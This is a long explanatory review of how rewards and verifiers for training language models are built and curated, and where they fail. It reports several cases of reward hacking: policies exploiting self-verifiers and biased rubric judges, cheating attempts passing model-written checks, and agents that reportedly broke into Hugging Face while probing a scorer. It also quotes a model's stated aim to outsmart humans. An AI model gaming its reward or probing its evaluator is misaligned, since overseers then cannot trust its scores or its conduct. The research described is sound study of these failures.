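The 7B coder averaged 50.4 across coding and mathematics, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. But in mathematics alone, three of the four models trained on curated mathematics problems scored higher than the coder's 39.1, and the best reached 45.8. On Llama, training with curated problems also led to a slightly higher combined average, 20.5 against 19.2. On the system's own kinds of task, the 3B model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the larger models kept improving.

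The gains were larger in mathematics than in coding, which is odd because all the training tasks were programs. Stepping through programs may teach careful reasoning, or the training may have mainly drawn out mathematics that the models already knew. Qwen's own post-trained 7B model scores 37.0, which fits the second explanation, and Shao and colleagues' coin-toss experiment is another reason to take it seriously.

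The reward for setting tasks of the right difficulty mattered less than the design suggests. When the researchers prompted an ordinary 7B model to set tasks but didn't train it to do so, its combined average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Using only deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3.

The Llama model sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Python only compares answers, so the reward did nothing to discourage this text. The paper concludes that such systems still need oversight.

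Absolute Zero meets the intermediate reading of "without human-curated grounding", since no human label or human-trained model selects among the rewards. But people wrote the rule used for every task, that an answer must match Python's, while the language model writes the problems. The system is therefore strong evidence that a model can write useful problems and weaker evidence that it can design a reward.

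### Proofs and integrals

Mathematical answers can also be checked without relying on a model's judgment. He and colleagues describe LADDER, a system that trains on indefinite integrals. Finding a formula for an integral can be difficult, but a program can test a proposed formula numerically at a handful of points. They also cite AlphaProof, which trained on millions of problems translated automatically into a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean then tests the proofs.

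The translation into Lean is the weak point. If a faulty translation requires a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, and Lean will correctly accept a proof that has no bearing on the original problem. A policy trained on many such problems could learn to look for contradictions.

He and colleagues expect such rewards to scale further because they think the checker stays equally reliable as the model improves. This is convincing for proof checkers but less so for software tests, because a more capable model may find gaps in the tests that a weaker one never reached.

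### A model that checks its own sums

He and colleagues tested the idea on Countdown, a puzzle like the one with 3, 3, 8 and 8, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote an expression and then, given a second prompt, judged whether it reached the target. The reward came from this judgment instead of a calculator.

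For both models, this self-verification led to much higher accuracy on new puzzles than an entropy reward did. Around step 200 the policy began to exploit the verifier, and the share of correct rewards dropped. That share then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true success rate rose throughout. Majority voting collapsed at around 1,000 steps even in its most stable run. A run would have to continue well beyond 1,000 steps to show that self-verification avoids collapse rather than delaying it.

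The experiment supports the gap as an explanation, but it is an odd example of an external reward because the verdicts came from the model itself. They could also be wrong, as the drop at step 200 shows. They were presumably useful because arithmetic is easy to check. The checking prompt mattered too. The 1.7B base model improved with only one of the two prompts that He and colleagues tried, whereas the post-trained version of the same model started above 60% and passed 80% with either prompt. Choosing the prompt therefore requires some known answers, as early stopping did.

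### Rewards from text that nobody rated

Text can also supply correct answers, because a program can hide the end of a document and compare the model's prediction with the real ending. He and colleagues review some systems that reward a model for predicting the next token correctly. Another system, called RLP, has the model reason before it predicts and rewards the reasoning by how much it improves the prediction.

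Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, use the same idea to train a reward model. They cut the text of mathematical web pages into passages and split each passage into a beginning and a continuation. In a batch of 32, each beginning has one true continuation and 31 that belong to other passages. They use the Bradley–Terry formula to train the reward model to score the true continuation above each of the others, so one batch yields $32\times31=992$ comparisons without any labelling. They also penalise very large scores, which otherwise made the reward model less dependable for picking the best of many answers.

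After 11 million tokens, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, had risen by up to 7.7 points on average and 16.1 points on mathematics. These are the highest gains reached during training, so they come from a point chosen partly by its score on the benchmark. When Fan and colleagues cut the text only between sentences, the average gain fell to 0.8 points. They think that cutting anywhere left more neighbouring passages from the same page in each batch, which made the wrong continuations harder to rule out.

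They then used the reward model to train two Llama policies. The Skywork models in the table learned from 26 million curated preference pairs. The "untrained" reward model has the same starting network as the one trained on web text but did not receive that training.

| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
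| Untrained | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Web text | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Skywork 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |

The web-text reward model came close to the two curated ones and beat both on one of the four tests. But the 3B policy gained 13.1 points on MATH with an untrained reward model, compared with 15.2 with the trained one. This is another case of a nearly uninformative reward raising a mathematics score. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvements to what the reward model learned, but that explains only the remaining 2.1 points.

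Human preferences still helped after training on web text. When a Llama 3B reward model was trained on a curated set of preferences, its average score on RewardBench 2 rose by 6.5 points if it started from the base model and by 10.4 points if it had first been trained on web text.

Nobody rated the continuations, but people wrote the web pages, and other researchers had already filtered them for mathematical content. The better-filtered of two collections gave the larger gain. This reward therefore has a good deal of human grounding, of a kind that the intermediate reading allows. It also inherits the pages' faults. If a page goes on to make a mistake, that mistake counts as the true continuation, and the reward model learns to prefer it to a correct but unrelated passage.

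### When a model writes the checker

Outside puzzles and formal proofs, someone has to write the check that decides whether a solution is correct. If a language model could write it, the model would be much closer to supplying its own reward. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 222 tasks, such as cancelling a booking, calling the right function or fixing a bug. A model received the instructions and the environment and wrote a program that returns PASS or FAIL. The researchers then ran the program on hidden solutions, which included unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat the check. The table shows five of the 19 models.

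| Model that wrote the verifiers | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Cheating attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |

All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. The verifier then rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that query. The model had tested the verifier beforehand, but only on a solution without the query, and that solution never passed either.

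Verifiers that rejected everything caused about nine in ten of the wrongful rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed. This kind of error is less harmful for training, because a verifier that rejects everything never rewards a flawed solution. With Astra's rates and a pool in which 40% of solutions are flawed, about 5% of those that pass would be flawed, compared with 12% for the good check in the earlier arithmetic. During training, though, the rate for cheating attempts may be more relevant.

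Language models that judge answers directly tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could fool some judges most of the time. Checks written as programs appear to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones, although the two sets of results come from different tasks and models.

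Discarding any verifier that rejects a solution known to be correct would remove most of the rigid ones. The model can sometimes produce that solution itself. In a shopping task, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the requested exchange, recorded the result, and wrote a verifier that compared other attempts with that result. The verifier accepted all nine valid solutions and rejected all eight invalid ones. But if the model misinterprets the task, its solution and verifier will contain the same error, and this check won't remove the verifier.

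Shared errors also affect machine-written software tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that these tests catch the sort of bugs that language models make but miss many that people make. Writing more tests helps little because, according to *MIST-RL* (2026), most of the later ones duplicate earlier ones. *MIST-RL* instead rewards a test writer for catching deliberately planted bugs that previous tests missed, which requires no human labels. Using the resulting tests to choose among candidate programs was 3.05% more accurate than using strong alternatives.

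The pattern of the remaining errors may matter more than their number. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which rewarding wrong answers at random did limited damage, but consistently rewarding the same kind of wrong answer could make training collapse. A gap in a test suite causes the consistent kind of error. Even a program that wasn't written to exploit the gap can pass if its bug is in something the tests don't cover.

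Models can also write the environment in which a policy acts, such as a simulated shop, but any bug in the shop then becomes part of what the policy learns. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the feedback and the experience separately from the policy. Even a bug-free environment doesn't determine which tasks should be in it. In Absolute Zero, a program that scrambles words gets the same reward as an equally hard one that schedules operating theatres. Its researchers decided that programming puzzles were worth practising and used human-written tests to check whether the practice had helped.

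### Human-made checks fail too

Human-written checks also contain errors, so comparing machine-written verifiers with a perfect human standard would be unfair. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the original checks were faulty. In 35 of the 45, the program that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports similar trouble in a well-known benchmark of 500 software repairs. Three experts had reviewed every problem before its release. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that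 used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the task didn't ask for. These rates apply only to problems that the model struggled with, but the audit still found about 82 flawed problems among the 500.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If the estimate is right, they must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, perhaps because some tests were too weak to detect an incomplete fix.

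The second audit also compared how well agents and engineers found faults. An automatic filter first picked out 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. They disagreed most over weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault more than twice as often. Agents can evidently do much of the work of auditing tasks, but they were least thorough about weak tests, the fault that a policy could most easily exploit.

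These audits weaken the claim that the chain of curators can safely stop at a human-made check. OpenAI still relied on engineers to establish which tests were wrong, so the audits don't show that people are dispensable. Running the code could not establish what a repair was supposed to do, because that depended on what the person who reported the bug intended.

### From correct to good

Tests can show that a program gives the right outputs, but not that it is readable. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) replaced tests with language-model judges that considered style and plausibility as well as likely correctness. The judges picked a partly different set of solutions, and in some settings, training on these worked at least as well as training on solutions that had passed tests. Qualities that tests don't measure can therefore be useful in training, but the benefit was measured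 by later performance on coding tasks, which is also judged by correctness.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish an aesthetic gap from gaps in factual recall and computation. Language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's writing to their own, much as a reader can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him, so a model could in principle reward writing that is better than its own. But it is hard to measure whether its preferences are right. In Countdown, He and colleagues could see the self-verifier's accuracy drop at step 200 because they had the true answers. Essays have no comparable answers to check against, so a verifier that had begun to reward fluent but empty writing might look the same as one that was working.

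Predicting text can teach a reward model slightly more than running code can, because people's writing contains their judgements of quality as well as facts. Fan and colleagues' reward model learned only from mathematical pages, yet its score on safety questions rose by 5.4 points. A model trained the same way on condolence letters would presumably learn what people usually write to the bereaved, which includes much that is kind but also many stock phrases that a grieving reader skips.

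A program can reject such a letter if it misspells the dead person's name or gets the date of the funeral wrong, but it can't identify which of the remaining letters would comfort somebody.

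## Long optimisation and what human-grounded curation adds

Most tests of reward models measure how often the model scores the better of two existing answers higher. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because the policy keeps moving towards whatever outputs the reward model scores highest, and the test may have contained hardly any outputs of that kind.

### Why a good ranking can fail

Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives the top score to one useless answer in every 1,000. About one random pair in 500 contains such an answer, so the judge scores about 99.8% on a test of pairwise accuracy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the one the judge scores highest is kept. The chance of keeping a useless answer is about 1% with ten answers, 63% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000. Reinforcement learning similarly favours answers that the judge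 scores highly.

Ordinary noise does less harm. If a score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both following bell curves with an average of zero, then the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the noise in a judge's scores varies as much as answer quality, the judge ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Quality still rises with the score, but only half as fast, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. This kind of noise can limit the gains from training, but the policy gets worse only if the errors are more extreme or more systematic.

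### The over-optimisation law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored them.

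They measured how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gain in true reward fitted the formula

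$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, true reward peaks at $d=5$ with a gain of 2.5. The gain falls back to zero at $d=10$, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started.

These coefficients are illustrative. Reaching the peak at $d=5$ by best-of-$n$ sampling would take about 200 billion answers, so nobody would get there. With $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, which takes only about 150 answers. Whether over-optimisation matters in practice therefore depends on how good the reward is and how strongly the policy is optimised against it.

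Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted a slightly different formula, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$. More labels led to higher true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is a common safeguard, worked no better in their setup than stopping early.

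*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which skip the separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

The second extension concerns the number of labels, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that a policy with a KL budget $K$ and $M$ comparisons can gain at most

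$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term reflects the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The labels contain no information about any others, so the best the policy can do is find the best of those $2M$. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln(pM)$, moving further from the starting policy brings no more true gain and risks a loss.

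Under this rule, the peak gain grows slowly with more data. Raising $M$ from 1,000 to a million increases $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gain followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, although $\ln M$ fitted nearly as well in several settings. The pattern also held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

That looks encouraging for machine-made labels, which often have fewer errors. But the errors here were random, so they averaged out over many comparisons, while a labeller's consistent preference for the wrong kind of answer would not average out. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training policies, and they left tests with human preferences to future work.

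### Judges and rubrics under training

The over-optimisation experiments used trained reward models, while much recent training uses a language model to grade answers against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they took the rubric criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and counted those that all three frontier models on a panel rejected.

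| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

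A judge that agreed with the panel on more than 80% of medical criteria was therefore giving mostly undeserved credit by the end. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gains after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, in nearly the same proportions, but the strong judge made about a seventh as many.

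A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

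The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, and about 76% of the weight in those rubrics also went to things an answer should contain. Having humans write the rubrics seems to reduce this imbalance but not remove it.

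Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program then compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. That would let a developer stop training near the right moment without known answers, which was not possible with the intrinsic rewards discussed earlier. But the gap kept shrinking to the end of the strong-judge run whose answers the panel scored poorly, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

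Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with newer policies. On medical questions, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were just too strict, its scores would have been lower throughout, so strictness can't explain why they fell while the training judge's rose. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the policy changed.

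The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy can't rely on any one criterion. With about half the criteria left out, the decline on science questions was 16.4 points instead of 21.5, so most of it remained. This adds almost no computation, because the judge grades the whole rubric anyway.

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore gave a judge one known bias at a time, in the form of a bonus for some irrelevant feature of an answer. In six of eight settings, the policy found the bonus, and its score from the unmodified judge stalled or fell. The policy found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers.

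The harm did not always show on general tests. One policy trained with the bias scored 23.7 for following instructions, down from 31.7 before any training, while the policy trained without the bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model does the grading, the policy trained with the bias scored 10.5 and the other scored 8.5, so a developer who relied on that test would have picked the policy that was worse at following instructions.

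These policies found the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. More capable systems may study the scorer deliberately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model is a useful check on the first only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this by taking the questions that two models both get wrong and counting how often they pick the same wrong answer. Overall agreement would be a poor measure, since two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Two models picked the same wrong answer substantially more often when both were individually accurate, and when they shared a developer or base architecture.

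*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, after correcting for accuracy. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes to it. Better models make fewer mistakes, so a check by another model may still leave fewer errors, but the second model would increasingly make the remaining errors too.

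In a recent example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, whereas two models guessing among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Colombian law is a narrow subject, and models may share fewer misconceptions in other fields.

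Grading errors overlap in a similar way. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several models whether a summary's claims could be traced to the original article. Their answers matched the human label 70–74% of the time. Two such judges with independent errors would agree on about 60% of cases, since $0.72^2+0.28^2\approx0.60$, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89%. With those figures, both must have been wrong on about 22% of the summaries, so either judge would have caught only about a fifth of the other's errors, less than the 30% caught by the poor check in the filtering example.

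However, the human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so some of the "errors" that the two models shared were probably mistakes in the labels. The labels can't have been all noise, because a model trained on such ratings predicted them better than any of the language-model judges did. The trained model may have learned something about attribution that the judges missed, or it may have learned only the raters' habits.

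### When selected outputs become training data

Shared errors do more damage when a model trains repeatedly on outputs that a curator has accepted. A simple calculation shows why. Take the good check from the filtering example, with its 60 sound and 40 flawed candidates. After each round, the generator learns to produce exactly the mixture that passed. If a share $q_i$ of the outputs is of type $i$ and the curator accepts a share $a_i$ of that type, the next share is

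$$q_i'=\frac{q_i a_i}{\sum_j q_j a_j}.$$

The table compares two versions of the check. In the first, the check has a 20% chance of accepting each flawed candidate. In the second, it always rejects the same 32 of the 40 flawed candidates and accepts the other 8, which share a flaw it can't detect.

| Rounds of training | Flawed share, random misses | Flawed share, one consistent blind spot |
|---|---|---|
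| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 3% | 13% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 18% |
| 40 | under 0.1% | 51% |
| 80 | under 0.1% | 89% |

The two versions look identical after one round. Repetition removes nearly all the flaws if the misses are random, but with a blind spot the flawed share falls and then rises again. It rises because the check accepts every output with the hidden flaw but only 95% of the sound ones. The rise is slow because each round lowers the ratio of sound to flawed outputs by only 5%. If the check accepted every sound output, the flawed share would stay at about 12%.

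Repeated selection favours whatever the curator accepts most readily, so a human curator who overrates confident prose would also end up with a lot of it. Human curators help only if their blind spots are smaller than the machine's or different from them, or if they notice a new fault and change what they accept. Real training differs from the calculation because a model never reproduces a mixture exactly and may introduce flaws absent from the original pool.

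### Human curation in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of human and machine curation. Fan and colleagues compared its reward models with one trained on web text. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all containing text that language models had written. When they added 12 million of these pairs to the training data without curating them, the reward model did no better than the one trained on their small starting set.

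The first stage of their curation covers about a million pairs and repeats a cycle eight times:

1. Annotators check a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They may consult search engines and language models, but they make the final decision.
2. A reward model trains on labels from language models, and the researchers measure its accuracy on the human-checked pairs.
3. A program finds unchecked pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes.
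4. Several language models label these new pairs. Their prompt includes similar pairs that people have already labelled.

The program retrieves up to eight new pairs for each checked pair. If the reward model gives the correct preference a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the program retrieves all eight. Otherwise it retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so it retrieves only one when $p$ is 0.9.

The second stage involves no human labelling. The system keeps a pair if its original label agrees with a reward model trained only on human-checked data, and also with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. If the best reward model gives a label low confidence, language models choose the label, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. This produced 26 million curated pairs. The human share was small. Fewer than 20 annotators worked through 2,000 to 3,000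 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs in total.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

Liu and colleagues repeated the first cycle with different curators to find out what the people contributed. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. They also compared the methods over all eight cycles. For the second column of results, they also trained on pairs that the curation had discarded, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

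| Curation after eight cycles | Accepted pairs only | With swapped pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | not applicable |
| Language models and a reward model | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| The same, guided by human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Swapping a label helps only if the original was wrong. Swapping labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, so the human labels apparently made the system much better at telling wrong labels from merely doubtful ones.

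### What the comparison isolates

This is good evidence that human guidance improved the labels in this pipeline, but weaker evidence that human judgement was essential, because the two arms also differ in other ways.

The annotators had to use a search engine to check factual claims, and they had language models run code to see whether it worked. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding notes that language models had written about each pair raised the gain to 1.1, and the full protocol with tools raised it to 3.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from the protocol and the tools. No arm gave language models the same tools without human examples. The models that did the labelling were mostly ordinary chat models at first, and models with web search joined only in the final stage.

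The machine-only arm also relied on human grounding. It filtered pairs with the best reward model from each cycle, and Liu and colleagues had chosen that model by its accuracy on human-checked labels. Without that help, the arm might have done worse, so the comparison probably understates the human contribution.

Agreement with the human-checked labels gives a finer picture.

| Who labelled the pairs again | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
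|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People had a bigger advantage over language models on subjective questions, as we would expect from the argument from authority. But the test measured answers against human labels, so it favours people and can't show whether a model that disagreed with those labels was wrong.

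Liu and colleagues report the result that most challenges the case for curation in their paper's appendix. They combined all the language models they had used for labelling into a single judge, without training it. The judge averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as their 8-billion-parameter model trained on curated data. It scored higher than that model on one test of objective correctness (89.6 against 83.4) and slightly lower on predicting human preferences (75.7 against 77.3).

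Given how capable the ensemble is as a judge, a gain of only 0.1 points from using models as curators is puzzling. The most likely explanation is that the early experiment used weaker models than the final ensemble, and the paper mentions the judges' limited ability as a possible cause. If so, the measured benefit of human curation partly reflects the limits of early-2025 models and may have shrunk since. The ensemble is also far too expensive to grade every answer in a long training run. Most of its members had learned from human preferences during post-training.

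### Human labels are not a gold standard

Uncurated human labels did poorly in the Skywork experiments. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The models trained on two large collections of preferences from the public site LMArena averaged 62.5 and 61.7, while the one trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, averaged 68.8. However, the larger LMArena collection gave the highest score of any dataset on a test of human preferences. The lowest average, 44.8, came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, but a reward model trained only on that topic is unlikely to do well on mathematics.

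Reward models trained on raw human votes thus seem to learn what people vote for, which is not always what is correct. Liu and colleagues also noticed in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. They describe this as under-studied, but it would help explain why adding more human votes is not enough.

Human grounding doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. In ordinary training from human feedback, the reward model is a proxy for people's judgements, just as Gao and colleagues' small models were proxies for the gold model. Curation can make the proxy more accurate, which should move the peak in their law further out, but it doesn't remove the peak.

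Whether human curation moves the peak in true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues trained policies with their finished reward models, and a Llama model's average on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9, compared with 34.4 when an older and larger Skywork model supplied the reward. But they compared human and machine-only curation only on fixed sets of answers, and did not train a policy against each version to see under which one true reward fell first.

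## What would show that such reward models can stand alone

Showing that these reward models can stand alone requires training policies against curated and uncurated rewards for long enough to see which policies people prefer, and why. Researchers have already built most of the components for this experiment, but it is harder to keep human judgement from influencing the uncurated rewards unnoticed.

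### Selecting a reward and measuring the result

People should probably judge the finished policies on open-ended tasks, and their doing so doesn't make the reward depend on them. Suppose 500 readers compare letters written by two finished policies, and the researchers publish the result whatever it is. The readers have measured the policies without changing either one. But if the researchers use the verdicts to choose which policy to publish or to adjust the reward, the method relies on human curation.

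Researchers can easily introduce human-curated grounding by accident, for example by keeping whichever run scores best on a human-made benchmark. To avoid this, they can develop the method on one set of tasks, write down every setting, and then run it on new tasks and report every run. Readers can also grade policies from the middle of training, as long as nobody who controls the training sees the grades until it ends.

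### Removing one human input at a time

The main experiment would have six arms and a control. The first arm would use every kind of human input, and each later arm would use one fewer than the arm before it.

| Arm | Human input removed | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing |
| 2 | Preference labels | A language model's verdicts |
| 3 | Fitness function | Metrics that a model derives from the task description |
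| 4 | Rubric | Criteria that a model writes |
| 5 | Choice of runs and stopping point | A rule fixed in advance, such as 2,000 steps with every run counted |
| 6 | The judge's post-training | A base model as judge |
| Control | All information in the reward | Random scores |

If arm 5 does as well as arm 1 but arm 6 does worse, the method doesn't need task-specific curation, though it still relies on preferences the judge learned in post-training.

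The order in which inputs are removed can distort the results. A rubric and a set of labels may contain much the same information, so that performance drops sharply only when both are removed. The whole loss would then appear at whichever removal came second. Restoring one input at a time to arm 6 would show whether this had happened. Cardenoso and Caarls did something similar when they gave LEARN-Opt human-written metrics without changing the rest of the system.

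Every arm of the comparison needs the same tools and the same amount of computation, counting failed runs and tuning. If human curators can use a search engine and the model can't, the comparison partly measures the effect of the search engine.

Machine-made and curated rewards could produce equal results because neither works. The random-reward control would reveal this, as a placebo group does in a drug trial. Coin-toss rewards have raised one model's mathematics score by 21 points, so the policy trained on curated rewards must first beat the one trained on random rewards by a clear margin. If readers prefer the curated policy to the random one only 53% of the time, a machine-made reward that scores 3 points below the curated one may be no better than random.

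### Why a high benchmark score is not enough

Skipping the training and testing each reward model on answers with known rankings would take much less compute. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such a test predicts the results of using a reward model. The test predicts results well when the reward model is used to pick the best of 16 answers. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and performance on other tests was 0.87.

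Benchmark scores are a poor predictor of how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and Direct Preference Optimization on the same preference data had raised it to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought it to about the same level. But some of the top-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement, because they were built on a model from a different lineage than the policy's.

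In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models and entered them on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from anonymous models. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce language models that people liked less.

One reason for the weak link is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these distances by the reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

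$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's answers. An invented example shows why it matters.

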